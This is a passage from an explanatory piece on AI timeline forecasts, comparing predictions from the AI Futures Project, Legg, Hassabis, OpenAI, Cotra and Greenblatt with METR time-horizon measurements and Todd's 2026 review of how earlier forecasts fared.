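Their largest reason for moving the date was METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the update depends largely on one heavily redacted report. They calculate that the assessment implies AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

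Earlier forecasts by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead relied more on time horizons. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that this would require a one-year time horizon at 80% success, down from three years in his previous forecast. If the horizon starts at three hours in April 2026 and doubles every four months, it doesn't reach one year until mid-2029. An earlier date would require the doublings to get faster or progress to speed up in some other way.

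In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that extrapolating time horizons has weaknesses. They say that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, and that no particular time horizon clearly corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

Two leaders of AI research at Google have given dates for AGI itself, one about as early as these and the other slightly later. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026). He defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive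 abilities. OpenAI is aiming for something narrower by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

Longer forecasts often come from older surveys. In one, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. That is a harder milestone than AGI because it includes physical work. In another, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081.

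| Forecast | Milestone | Date | How it treats training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Indirectly, through effective computation |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Personal judgment |
| OpenAI | Supervised automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | Company goal |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Personal judgment |
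| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Expects automated research to get round it |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long software tasks at 50% success | 2033 | Explicitly, through total research computation |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2052 | Explicitly, with a multiplier for task length |

Of these, only Cotra's forecast includes a separate term for the computation needed to train on longer tasks. Whitfill and colleagues model computation explicitly but do not separate out the part used for reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project's original model used time horizons to set the effective computation needed for an automated coder, so slower growth in computation would delay its dates. Cotra's and Whitfill's forecasts give the latest dates in the table, but both predate the progress of 2026, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

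### How earlier forecasts fared

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, typically expecting in six months what took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
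|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in 2024: median around 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

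Todd also reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project. Naam cites it as an example of exaggeration because its time horizons are more than 100 times longer than those he finds on real work. Both can be right, since a scenario can predict revenue and benchmark scores well while overstating how reliably models do ordinary work.

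The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts show how quickly a reasonable update can go out of date. In August 2025 he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AGI before 2029 seemed "substantially less likely". He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by that August. Instead, time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

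The eight-hour mark probably came about half a year later. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The leading models had reached about 40 hours by November.

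This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume an early slowdown, including forecasts that reinforcement learning would run out of easy gains in 2026. It is weaker evidence about month-long projects in ordinary workplaces, because most of the measures that forecasters underestimated involve tasks with clear answers. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.
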